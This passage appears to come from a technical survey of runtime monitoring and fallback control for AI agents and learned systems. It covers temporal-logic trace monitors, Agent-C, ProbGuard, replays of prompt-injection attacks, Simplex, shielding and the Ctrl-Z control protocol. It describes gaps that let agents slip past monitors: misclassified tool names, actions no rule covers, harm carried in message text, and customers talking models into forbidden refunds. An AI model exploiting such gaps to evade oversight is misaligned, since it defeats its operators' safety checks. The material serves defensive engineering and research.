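The agents could usually repair the failures that had gone unnoticed. Cao and colleagues called Codex back for every failure without telling it what had changed. It repaired 69 of the 77 failures that had raised no alarm in Seaquest, all 37 with the servers and all 55 in AppWorld. Some weaker models often failed at the repair too.

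A sensible check can miss a failure if the condition it depends on never occurs. In Seaquest, the player's submarine rescues divers, and one program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. In the changed game, the divers swam away and the submarine never reached one, so the check was always satisfied and raised no alarm when rescues fell to zero.

The improvement process had rewarded only high scores, so the agents had no reason to write good checks. Outside AppWorld, the standard instructions did not mention that an alarm would call the agent back. Cao and colleagues added a paragraph explaining that only a broken check would call the agent back. The share of failures that new Codex programs missed then fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. All the new Seaquest programs checked that rescues kept happening. In AppWorld, where a program cannot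 see whether its report is right, the new programs compared the answers to separate requests, much as in metamorphic testing. Three open models given the same paragraph still missed 84% to 100% of failures.

The general monitor's own weakness is that it reacts to any change. In Seaquest, Kangaroo and the server task, it raised alarms in 52% to 69% of the changed cases in which the program still worked. In Craftax, it raised alarms on 68% of days when nothing had changed, which makes it useless there. It also had ordinary runs to learn from, unlike the programs' own checks.

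The size of the gap is uncertain outside AppWorld, because few programs had checks and a handful of changes caused most of the failures. For Kangaroo, the data are compatible with a miss rate as low as 8%. In AppWorld, Cao and colleagues changed the definition of a failure after their original definitions had produced too few failures. But they fixed the new definition before starting a second study with 16 new programs, which gave a similar result.

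To estimate the loss in performance, the researchers replayed ten-day periods in which the environment changed during the first few days. Without repair, the failing Seaquest programs achieved 35% of their normal success. This rose to 46% when Codex was called after an alarm from the program's own checks, and to 81% when it was called after an alarm from the general monitor. With the program's own checks, replacing Codex with a perfect repairer would have added only one percentage point.

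## Monitoring the sequence of events

The general monitor in Cao and colleagues' experiments learned from ordinary runs. In runtime verification, people instead write down a property that every run should have, and a program called a *trace monitor* checks it. The monitor reads the events of a run as they occur and reports after each one whether the property holds, is broken or is still undecided.

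### From actions to events

Suppose the company whose language-model agent pays its invoices adds the rule that the agent must not pay an invoice before a manager has approved it. The engineers first *instrument* the system, which means adding code that records the relevant actions. The agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other programs such as a payment service, so this code usually goes in a wrapper around each tool. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) distinguishes wrappers that hold a call until the monitor has given its verdict from wrappers that only report the call. A monitor can detect violations with either, but it can prevent them only if the wrapper holds the call.

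The engineers then write code that turns each recorded action into an event. A call to the payment service may have twenty fields, but its event may be just pay(17), where 17 is the invoice number. Ferrando gives an exact condition for what the code can leave out. If two runs produce the same events, the property must have the same verdict for both. If the code drops the invoice number, approving invoice 17 and paying invoice 17 produces the same events as approving invoice 17 and paying invoice 18, so no monitor can distinguish the permitted payment from the forbidden one.

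An approval event should come from the system in which managers approve invoices, because a model's statement that a manager approved an invoice is not evidence that one did. The engineers also have to decide whether a "pay" event means that the agent tried to pay or that the money left the account. If the wrapper blocks an unapproved payment, the attempt belongs in the audit log. But a monitor that counts the attempt as a payment will treat the rule as permanently broken, and it may block the same payment after the manager approves it.

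### Compiling the rule

Engineers usually write such properties in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Three operators are enough for the examples here:

- *always p*: *p* is true now and at every later event.
- *eventually p*: *p* is true now or at some later event.
- *once p*: *p* is true now or was true at some earlier event.

For a single invoice, the rule is "always (if pay, then once approve)".

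A tool translates this formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as events arrive. The tool labels a state true if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the property, false if none does, and undecided otherwise.

The automaton for the payment rule has three states and starts in Waiting, where the verdict is undecided. An approval moves it to Approved, where the verdict is true, and a payment moves it to Violated, where the verdict is false. Any other event leaves it in Waiting. Once it is in Approved or Violated, it stays there. The table shows two traces that contain the same events in different orders.

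| Event | Approval first | Verdict | Payment first | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice arrives | Undecided | Invoice arrives | Undecided |
| 2 | Approve | True | Pay | False |
| 3 | Pay | True | Approve | False |

For each event, the monitor looks up one entry in a table and stores the new state, which takes almost no time. In the worst case, the size of the automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but formulas for rules like this one are short.

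With many invoices, the rule must match each payment to its own approval: for every invoice *i*, always (if pay(*i*), then once approve(*i*)). Logic that combines "for every" with temporal operators is called first-order temporal logic. A monitor for this rule must store the numbers of all approved invoices. It can never report that the rule is permanently satisfied, because more invoices could arrive, so its verdict stays undecided unless the agent breaks the rule.

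The operators can also carry time limits. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, give the example of a rule that lets an agent export data only if the user consented within the last 24 hours. If the user consents at hour 0, an export at hour 12 is allowed and one at hour 48 is a violation. If the user consents again at hour 50, an export at hour 60 is allowed. A time limit also lets the monitor delete old entries.

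Kekatos and colleagues used MonPoly, an existing monitor for first-order temporal logic. On their logs it processed between 52,000 and about 800,000 events per second and used at most 14 MB of memory. A language model usually takes seconds to choose its next action, so a monitor like this adds negligible delay.

### What a finite trace can settle

A *safety property* is one whose violation can always be detected after finitely many events. "No payment before approval" is an example. The payment-first trace violates it at the second event, and no later event can change the verdict.

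A *liveness property* is a requirement that something eventually happens, such as "the supplier eventually gets paid". A payment would confirm this property, but no finite trace can refute it, because the payment could still happen after the trace ends. Liveness properties matter because an agent that does nothing satisfies many safety properties, such as "the agent never pays without approval".

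A deadline turns the liveness property into a safety property. "The company pays every approved invoice within 30 days" is violated once an approved invoice has gone unpaid for more than 30 days. The automaton for each invoice starts counting down from 30 at approval. Payment stops the countdown, but if the count runs out first, the automaton moves to Violated. *PROBGUARD* (Wang and Wei, 2025) uses this construction for traffic rules. One rule requires a self-driving car to start within 10 seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. The automaton counts those 10 seconds as 100 steps of a tenth of a second.

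The countdown needs regular clock events because a missing payment produces no event, and a monitor that runs only when an event arrives would raise no alarm. Counting other events instead of time can also cause errors. In Ferrando's example, a rule requires an approval within the last six events. If the engineers later filter out diagnostic events, an approval that was too old falls within the limit and the monitor accepts it.

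The end of a session also acts as a deadline. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), a rule that requires a response to a trigger stays undecided while the response is missing, and counts as failed if the session ends without it. That verdict is useful for an audit but comes too late to help during the session.

Rushby illustrates a property worth monitoring with an incident from February 2005. An Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London when one engine ran down for lack of fuel and a second began to lose power, although other tanks still held fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, with the one that the system rated healthier in control. Its outputs had failed, so it stopped moving fuel to the tanks that fed the engines and did not warn the crew. It stayed in control, probably because the other computer had an even lower health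 rating. A backup low-fuel warning did not reach the crew either, because the warning system discarded backup data as long as it classified at least one fuel computer as working. The crew opened valves by hand and landed safely in Amsterdam.

Rushby proposes building monitors from the claims in a system's assurance case. For the A340, one such claim might be that whenever a tank feeding an engine runs low, the crew gets a warning within a minute. A monitor for this claim checks only the tank levels and the warnings, regardless of which computer is in charge. It would have raised an alarm a minute after the first tank ran low, provided its tank readings did not pass through the failed computer. Without the one-minute limit, the monitor could not have reported a violation during the flight, because the warning could still have come later.

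A property is *monitorable* if, after every finite trace, some finite continuation would allow a final verdict of true or false. All safety properties are monitorable. "Every approved invoice eventually gets paid", without a deadline, is not monitorable if invoices can keep arriving. The verdict is always undecided because any unpaid invoice may still get paid, and another may always arrive and stay unpaid forever. Even a monitorable property may never get a final verdict. For example, the monitor for many invoices reports "undecided" for as long as the agent obeys the rule.

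### Rules about the order of an agent's actions

AgentSpec, by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, is a language for rules about agents. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. For example, a rule might require the user's confirmation whenever the agent calls the payment tool with an amount above a limit.

In December 2025, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues released Agent-C, which they compared with AgentSpec in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025). Agent-C's rules specify which calls must come before or after others, and their conditions can refer to the results of earlier calls and the current contents of a database. For example, one rule lets a shop's customer-service agent fetch an order's details only if it has already successfully looked up the customer by email and the order belongs to that customer.

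Before a tool call runs, Agent-C adds it to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If no continuation of the run could satisfy the rules, Agent-C rejects the call and has the model generate another. The same test determines which states of an automaton are labelled false.

Kamath and colleagues tested both systems on τ-bench, a suite of simulated customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. It has 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. Each set has a written policy, which Kamath and colleagues translated into both rule languages themselves. An agent using Qwen3-32B, an open model, followed the policy in 38% of the shop tasks without monitoring, 84% with AgentSpec, and 100% with Agent-C.

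The agent completed 26% of the shop tasks without a monitor, 37% with AgentSpec and 53% with Agent-C. These figures count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the policy, so some of the gain comes from the definition. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C (39% compared with 36%).

Stronger models broke fewer rules on ordinary tasks, but some were easy to talk into breaking them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the shop's policy in 93% of ordinary tasks. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 scenarios in which the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a refund to a different account. The model completed the forbidden task in five of these scenarios without a monitor and in none with Agent-C.

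Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C lets through is compatible with the written rules, so they should expect a score of 100%. That score confirms that the program enforces the rules, but not that the rules express the whole policy. They did not report how often AgentSpec or Agent-C rejected a call that the policy allows (the false-alarm rate). On ordinary shop and airline tasks, the agent averaged 333 seconds per task without a monitor, 409 with AgentSpec and 480 with Agent-C. Some of the extra time probably comes from the agent retrying after a rejection.

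### Predicting a violation

The monitors described so far raise an alarm when an action breaks a rule. ProbGuard, by Wang, Wei and colleagues, tries to raise the alarm earlier by estimating the probability that the rest of the run will be safe. Its developers include the three who built AgentSpec.

ProbGuard describes each moment of a run by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen, and each combination of facts is a state. ProbGuard counts how often one state follows another in recorded runs. These frequencies form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. The probability of staying safe is 0 in an unsafe state. In any other state, it is the average of the probabilities for the possible next states, weighted by how often each one follows.

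Suppose the robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. In the recorded runs, when the robot was in the kitchen with the stove on, it turned the stove off half the time and left half the time. When it left, it came back in time in 80% of cases. If nothing can go wrong once the robot has come back or turned the stove off, its probability of staying safe is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 while it is still in the kitchen and 0.8 once it has left. With a threshold of 0.85, ProbGuard would raise an alarm as soon as the robot left, up to ten minutes before it broke the rule.

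Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on SafeAgentBench, a set of simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini choosing the actions. Without a monitor, 41% of the runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59% of the tasks. With a threshold of 0.9 and a warning added to the agent's prompt after each alarm, these figures fell to 14% and 48%. Stopping the run after an alarm reduced unsafe runs to 3%, but the agent completed 10% of the tasks. Because ProbGuard can compute the probabilities for all states in advance, each check took less than 50 milliseconds.

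Wang and Wei measured false alarms only in a driving simulator, where neural networks and hand-written code controlled the car and no language model was involved. In seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic rule, ProbGuard always gave some warning. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no alarms on safe drives, and its warnings came up to 15.84 seconds ahead. But in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead, and in one it came only a hundredth of a second ahead, less than the tenth of a second each check takes. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, where ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so its alarms could not distinguish safe drives from unsafe ones.

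The probabilities also have weaker statistical support than the method could give. Wang and Wei learned each chain from 30 runs, but they calculate that the household tasks need at least 530 runs, and some of them about 100,000, for 95% confidence that the estimated probabilities of staying safe are within 0.1 of the true ones. The calculation also assumes that the chosen facts contain everything relevant about the past. ProbGuard does not update the chain during use, so its probabilities describe the agent that produced the recorded runs. If a supplier replaced the model, the operator would have to collect new runs, whereas a written rule about approvals would still apply.

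### Replaying recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues replayed published records of agents through MonPoly instead of running any agents. One source was AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The other was STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks in which each tool call looks harmless until the last one causes harm.

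The monitor MonPoly checked five general rules, each requiring approval before a certain kind of action: deleting things, switching off protections, spending money, sending data out, and operating a device or changing its settings. In the AgentDojo records of GPT-4o, an older model, MonPoly raised an alarm in 70% of the 1,931 successful attacks and in 29% of the 123 harmless runs. In STAC, it raised an alarm at the harmful last step in 72% of the attacks. A second monitor, which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, and a third, which uses a different algorithm, flagged exactly the same STAC attacks, so the results are unlikely to be due to a bug in MonPoly.

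The AgentDojo figures provide little evidence about temporal logic, because none of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs contains an approval. In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction at the start and cannot approve anything later. The condition "once approve" is therefore always false, so the rules raise an alarm at every risky kind of action. In the banking tasks, which usually involve spending money, MonPoly flagged 97% of the successful attacks and 79% of the harmless runs.

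A rule that uses the history is better at telling attacks from harmless runs. In one example, the agent makes the same three calls in both runs: it reads its inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier from the past transactions, and in the attack it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an email. Kekatos and colleagues therefore wrote a rule that allows payments only to accounts already in the records. It raised alarms on 6 of 25 harmless banking runs, compared with 11 of 25 for the general rule about spending money, but detection of attacks fell from 79% to 70%. Such a rule depends on records that an attacker cannot alter, and Kekatos and colleagues found it more robust when it accepted only data returned by the agent's own lookups.

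An alarm can prevent harm only if it comes early enough. With the five general rules, the first alarm came before the final harmful call in 52% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, and at that call in another 18%. A monitor that held each call for checking could in principle have stopped these attacks. But a replay cannot show what the agent would have done after a rejection, or how many harmless tasks it would still have completed.

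The table summarises the main results, all reported by the researchers who ran the tests. The rules for AgentSpec and Agent-C and the unsafe states for ProbGuard were specific to the benchmark, so these systems' results depend on people having prepared for those tasks. The last row uses the five general rules.

| Monitor | Rules | Test | Detection | False alarms | Tasks completed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
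| AgentSpec | Trigger, conditions and response | τ-bench, shop tasks, Qwen3-32B | Policy followed in 84% of tasks (38% without a monitor) | Not reported | 37% (26% without a monitor) | 23% more time per task, shop and airline together |
| Agent-C | Order of calls, with data | τ-bench, shop tasks, Qwen3-32B | Policy followed in 100% of tasks | Not reported | 53% (26% without a monitor) | 44% more time per task, shop and airline together |
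| ProbGuard with warnings, threshold 0.9 | Unsafe states and learned probabilities | SafeAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini | Unsafe runs reduced from 41% to 14% | Not reported for these tasks | 48% (59% without a monitor) | Under 50 milliseconds per check |
| MonPoly | First-order temporal logic | AgentDojo records, GPT-4o | 70% of successful attacks | 29% of harmless runs | No live agent | No live agent |

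### Turning calls and conversations into events

MonPoly's verdicts depend on the code that classifies each tool call. Kekatos and colleagues classified tools by keywords in their names. Their first list treated any name containing "ack" as an acknowledgement, and therefore as an approval. Because "Slack" contains "ack", the monitor recorded an approval whenever an agent invited someone to a Slack workspace, and raised no alarms for the rest of the run. After they corrected the list, detection in the Slack tasks rose from 40% to 64%.

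The corrected list still agreed with a person's classification on only 47 of 54 tool names. Under three other classifications, detection on AgentDojo ranged from 69% to 80% and false alarms from 26% to 44%. Classifying tools is harder when the system changes after release. If the operator adds a tool called `settle_bill`, its name matches none of the keywords, so the monitor receives no payment event when the agent uses it. The agent can then pay an unapproved invoice without raising an alarm, even though the temporal rule is still correct.

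Approvals are difficult to monitor because people often give them in conversation. In 52% of the recorded conversations in τ-bench, where the customer takes part throughout, Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before the agent changed anything. A monitor needs that permission recorded as an event, so a person or program has to decide whether "yes, go ahead" refers to this refund or to the question before it. If a language model makes that decision, the monitor's verdict can be wrong whenever the model misreads the conversation.

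Agent-C uses a simpler method. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool that records the user's confirmation in the trace. But the agent itself calls this tool, so the event shows only that the agent recorded a confirmation, which by Ferrando's standard is not evidence that the user approved.

### Missing and mistaken rules

A monitor raises no alarm about an action that no rule covers. All 136 STAC attacks that MonPoly missed ended in such an action, such as a change to a spam filter or a calendar. In another collection of records, an agent gave a dog-walker permanent access to a smart lock without the owner's consent. None of the five general rules applied. A rule against granting permanent access without consent caught it, but Kekatos and colleagues wrote that rule after reading the record.

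Language models could help by writing more rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's policy into Agent-C's language. With these rules, an agent based on Qwen3-8B followed the policy in 100% of tasks and completed 42% of them, the same results as with the hand-written rules. Claude's rules also included some unnecessary checks. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one set of tasks, whose policy was already clear and written down.

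*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) argues that engineers should not accept model-written rules without formal validation, because a subtle flaw can undermine the guarantee the monitor is meant to provide. For example, a model might translate the payment rule as "always (if pay, then eventually approve)", which looks plausible but allows the agent to pay first and get approval later. The payment-first trace in the earlier table exposes the mistake, because a monitor for this formula raises no alarm on it. Testing each rule on a few traces that should pass and a few that should fail is therefore a precaution that takes little effort, although it requires someone who knows which traces should fail.

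### Harm that leaves no mark on the trace

The order of an agent's calls doesn't help detect harm that lies in what the agent writes. An email that thanks a client and an email that discloses the client's medical history can produce the same event. Kekatos and colleagues put about 29% of the STAC attacks in this category because the harm is in a text or in the agent's trust in false information. They also ran the five rules on R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records in which most of the unsafe cases involve leaked private information, misinformation or bad advice. MonPoly flagged 24% of the unsafe records and 16% of the safe ones, so an alarm was only weak evidence of harm.

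Engineers can add a classifier that reads the text and produces an event such as "contains medical data". The monitor can then enforce a rule about when the agent may send such text, but it inherits the classifier's misses and false alarms. Monitors that read a network's inputs or internal activations also have error rates that engineers have to measure. Ferrando's guarantee that a monitor prevents every violation holds only if every effect of the agent passes through an instrumented point.

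## Blocking unsafe actions and switching to a fallback

When a trace monitor blocks a forbidden action, the system still needs a next action. A *fallback controller* is a simpler, better-assured component that takes over when a monitor raises an alarm. The idea started with ordinary programs, which can often go back and try again after an error.

### Recovery blocks

Brian Randell introduced recovery blocks in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1975, reprinted in 1978). He wanted systems to survive mistakes in the design of their software as well as hardware failures. A recovery block contains several programs for the same task, called alternates, and an *acceptance test*. It works as follows:

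1. Save the state of the computation.
2. Run the main alternate.
3. Apply the acceptance test to the result. If it passes, continue with the rest of the program.
4. If the result fails the test, or the alternate crashes or takes too long, restore the saved state and run the next alternate.

If no alternate passes the test, the block fails, and any recovery block around it restores its own saved state. Unlike in N-version programming, results are not put to a vote, so the method relies on the test to judge whether each result is acceptable.

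*Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Melliar-Smith, 1983) describes a sorting program whose acceptance test checks that the output is in order and has the same sum as the input. This test would accept 1, 3, 4 as a sorted version of 1, 5, 2, because both add up to 8. The recovery block would then return the wrong answer without running its second sorting program.

The test must also be one that every alternate can pass. If the main program cannot add an item to a list, a later alternate might leave the list unchanged and issue a warning. Shrivastava and Akinpelu point out in *Fault-Tolerant Sequential Programming Using Recovery Blocks* that a shared test can then be no stricter than the weakest alternate allows. They suggest adding a stricter test that applies only to the main program.

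Melliar-Smith calculated how much a recovery block can help. Suppose the main program gives a wrong result once in 1,000 runs and the test misses one error in 100. If these failures are independent, a wrong result gets through about once in 100,000 runs. A third or fourth alternate barely changes this figure, because an error that the test misses never triggers the alternates. Now suppose one more run in 10,000 goes wrong because the program and the test share a mistake, such as a misread specification. About 11 wrong results in 100,000 runs then get through, compared with 110 without the recovery block, so the improvement falls from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10.

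To restore the state, Melliar-Smith's design saves the old value of a variable just before the program first changes it, because copying the whole memory before each block would be slow. This restores only what the computer stores, but a failed program may already have affected equipment under its control, as Johnson notes in *Software Design Techniques*. For example, if the program opened a valve, restoring its memory doesn't return the water that flowed out.

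Programs that exchange messages can also undo one another's work. Suppose program B saves its state and sends a message to program A. A then saves its state, replies to B, and fails. Restoring A undoes the reply, so B has to return to its saved state too. That undoes B's message, so A has to go back further. Randell and Xu (2025) recall in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* that the 1975 paper named this the domino effect and proposed "conversations" to prevent it. In a conversation, the programs save their states together before they interact, and none leaves until all have passed their tests.

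Melliar-Smith concluded that recovery blocks alone would not make flight-control software reliable enough, because faults that survive thorough validation will often escape the acceptance test too. He thought recovery blocks would be more useful for upgrades, where an airline could run a new program, perhaps one with better fuel economy, as the main program and keep the old, thoroughly validated one as an alternate.

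### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's Simplex architecture applies this idea to physical systems, which cannot be restored to a saved state. It has an unverified advanced controller, a simple, verified fallback controller, and a switch that selects which one controls the system.

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains how this differs from a recovery block. A checker can verify that a list is sorted, but it may be impossible to verify that a steering command is the right one. The command is still safe to carry out if it leaves the system in a state where the fallback controller can keep the system safe. The switch therefore only needs to predict the state that the command will lead to.

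The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The secondary controller uses the simpler control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Sha writes that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

Engineers have to verify that faults in the advanced controller cannot corrupt the fallback or the switch, and that the fallback always runs in time and works correctly. They do not have to verify the advanced controller, so it can be a neural network or even a person. One of Sha's examples is a pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. The pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button.

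### When to switch: a braking example

Suppose an unverified controller drives a car towards a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s. The fallback controller only brakes, slowing the car by 5 m/s every second, and the brakes take 0.5 seconds to act after the switch. The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the delay. Braking from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes *v*²/(2*a*), which is 400/10 = 40 m. The switch must therefore happen while the obstacle is at least 50 m away.

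This assumes the switch measures the distance continuously. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, the car may be just over 50 m away at one check and 2 m closer at the next, so the limit has to be 52 m. The advanced controller could also accelerate the car during the 0.6 seconds before the brakes act. At 3 m/s², the car would reach 21.8 m/s and cover 12.5 m in that time, then need another 47.5 m to stop.

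| Conditions | Distance at which to switch |
|---|---|
| Continuous checking, constant speed before braking | 50 m |
| A check every 0.1 seconds | 52 m |
| The same, and the car may accelerate until the brakes act | 60 m |
| The same, on a wet road that halves the deceleration | 108 m |

The guarantee holds only if these figures are right for the actual car and road. If the switch acts at 50 m but the road is wet, the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that Simplex may fail in this way when a physical fault changes how a system responds, and propose a version that also monitors for such changes.

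Switching too early is safe but wasteful. At 10 m/s the car needs only 15 m to stop, so a switch that always acted at 60 m would stop it well short of a parking space. Engineers therefore compute a *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. In this example, each state is a combination of speed and distance.

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, note that many papers assume a verified fallback and a correct switch. Verification tools make cautious estimates, and the errors accumulate, so the computed region of states that the fallback can handle is often much smaller than the real one. In their method, the fallback takes over whenever the advanced controller is about to leave the computed region. A program then tries to prove that the fallback could have handled the state the advanced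 controller was heading for. If the proof succeeds, the program adds that state to the region, and the switch no longer intervenes there. If it fails, the program looks for a short sequence of commands that would lead back into the region. The system can therefore become less restrictive during use without losing its proof of safety.

Developers don't need to verify the fallback in advance if the system can check its plans as it runs. For example, a self-driving car could carry out a new command only after confirming that it would still have a safe stopping plan afterwards, and otherwise follow the last plan that passed this check. Developers must instead verify the program that checks the plans.

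### Shielding a learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program, usually called an agent, by trial and error, rewarding it for good results. The agent will therefore try some harmful actions unless something stops it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed a *shield* that either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe action with a safe one.

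A tool builds the shield in advance from a safety property and a simplified model of the environment. It treats control as a game in which the environment makes the worst moves the model allows. The tool finds every state from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, and the shield permits only actions certain to lead to those states.

One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while a valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. Opening it can therefore add up to 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. Closing it can lower the level by up to 3 litres before it can reopen, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches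 4 litres. A monitor that raised an alarm only at 99 litres could be too late to prevent an overflow.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield forbids an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a safety violation. In one of their early tests, a small neural network learned to drive a simulated car around a block. The car was still crashing at the end of training without a shield, but with one it learned faster and never crashed. In the video game Seaquest, a shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and the agent's scores stayed about the same. Their tool computed the shields for the car and for a water tank in two seconds or less, because the models of these systems left out everything that did not affect safety.

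The shield usually has to stay in place after training. If it replaces an unsafe action with a safe one and the agent receives the reward for the safe action, the agent does not learn to avoid the unsafe one.

Almost ten years later, shields are still rare in practice. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to a lack of convenient tools and to the expertise needed to write a model of the environment. Their software connects shields to standard training programs, but it generates the model automatically only for their own collection of small grid worlds, so users still have to write one for any other environment.

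Their shields also handle actions with random outcomes. The software calculates the risk of each action, which is the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a limit set by the user, such as 5%. If every action exceeds the limit, the shield allows only the least risky ones. However, a limit on each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. If each action has a 5% chance of immediate disaster and otherwise returns the agent to safety, the chance of disaster within 20 such actions is 64%.

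*ProSh* (2025) learns to estimate the risks, so it does not need a written model. Its guarantee then depends on the accuracy of these estimates, which may be poor early in training. Its theoretical results also mainly concern environments without chance events.

### Run-time assurance in aviation

The best-known fallback in aviation is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began to install in F-16 fighters in 2014. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an automatic recovery and compares that path with a map of the terrain. If the recovery is about to become impossible, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. The method is the same as in the braking calculation, but it works in three dimensions and the pilot takes the place of the unverified controller.

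In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled his F-16 out of its dive. According to Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, the system had saved eight pilots in seven incidents by July 2019. The designers ranked avoiding a collision third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. Pilots who often had to fight the system would probably turn it off.

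Engineers have also put monitors around learned components. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), by Darren Cofer and colleagues, describes a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The team added several kinds of monitor and a separately assured response to alarms, and in their demonstration the aircraft stayed safe even when the network was faulty. Taxiing suits this approach because an aircraft on the ground can usually respond to an alarm by stopping.

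Their design followed ASTM F3269, an industry standard for using monitors and simpler backup functions to limit the behaviour of complex aircraft functions. The first edition, from 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition extended this to aircraft systems in general.

An automatic response can also make an emergency worse. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a severe upset, with the aircraft rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. According to Rushby, the display system was programmed to treat such a rate as implausible, so it reset itself and the pilots' screens went blank, even though the reading was correct. A reset would have been harmless on the ground, but here it removed instruments the crew needed to regain control.

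In *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, Rushby also criticises automation that hands a difficult situation to the pilot without warning. A human pilot hands over control explicitly, so that someone is always flying. He cites Air France Flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected because of unreliable airspeed readings. Pilots are told to hold pitch and thrust steady in that situation, and Rushby argues that the automation could have done this itself.

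Rushby believes that independent monitors for obstacles would "surely" have prevented several fatal crashes of self-driving cars, including one in March 2018 in which an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. That crash also shows how false alarms can lead a developer to disable a monitor's response. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported that the car's software determined 1.3 seconds before the impact that emergency braking was needed. Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour, and relied on the operator to intervene.

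### Fallbacks for AI agents

A recovery block works well for a language-model agent if all the agent's effects stay inside a computer that the operator can restore. For example, if an agent edits a company's software, the operator can save a copy beforehand, run the tests afterward, and restore the copy if the tests fail. A failed attempt wastes little more than time, but this protects the company only from faults that the tests catch.

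Outside such an environment, stopping may itself be unsafe. If a monitor switches off the household robot from the earlier example while it is cooking, the stove stays on. Even when stopping is safe, it can leave tasks unfinished. In Wang and Wei's simulated household tasks, stopping prevented most of the unsafe runs, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. Developers can sometimes define a safer place to stop. For example, an agent that moves customer records to a new database could finish copying the current record before it halts, and delete the old records only after someone has checked the copies.

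Many of an agent's actions also cannot be exactly reversed. A company can ask for a refund after a wrong payment, but the recipient may already have spent the money. A second email can correct a mistake, but it cannot make the recipient forget a medical history disclosed in the first. If other agents have acted on the email, the company faces the domino effect and has no saved states to return to.

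The largest gap is the lack of a trusted controller to fall back on. Braking is a simple response that works in most traffic, but no simple program can take over when an agent is halfway through negotiating a contract. The usual substitute is to reject the action and have the model propose another, as Agent-C does. This can prevent a particular violation, but the new action comes from the same untrusted model.

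In *Ctrl-Z* (2025), Aryan Bhatt and colleagues tested a version of this method on an agent they had set up to secretly download and run malicious code during system-administration tasks. Their best protocol generated extra versions of suspicious commands and took earlier steps into account. It reduced the attack success rate from 58% to 7%, while a harmless agent's performance fell by 5%. Unlike a Simplex proof, this result covers only the attacks and tasks tested.

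Operators can also arrange the work so that a simple fallback is enough. For example, the agent can prepare emails as drafts and payments as a batch, so that a monitor or a person can reject them before they take effect. In Simplex terms, the agent stays in the recoverable region until someone releases the batch. A person then has to approve only the few irreversible actions, which matters because people who receive too many requests may approve them without reading. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that restricting the files and network connections available to its coding agent, Claude Code, had reduced permission requests by 84% in internal use. This figure does not measure how much harm the restrictions prevented.

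If an action can be reversed only for a limited time, the operator can calculate how soon the monitor must check it, much as in the braking example. Suppose a bank lets a company cancel a payment within 30 minutes of making it, and the employee on duty may take 20 minutes to respond to an alarm. The monitor then has to raise the alarm within 10 minutes of the payment. If nobody is on duty at night, the agent should hold its payments until the morning.

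## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and rising error rates in learned models

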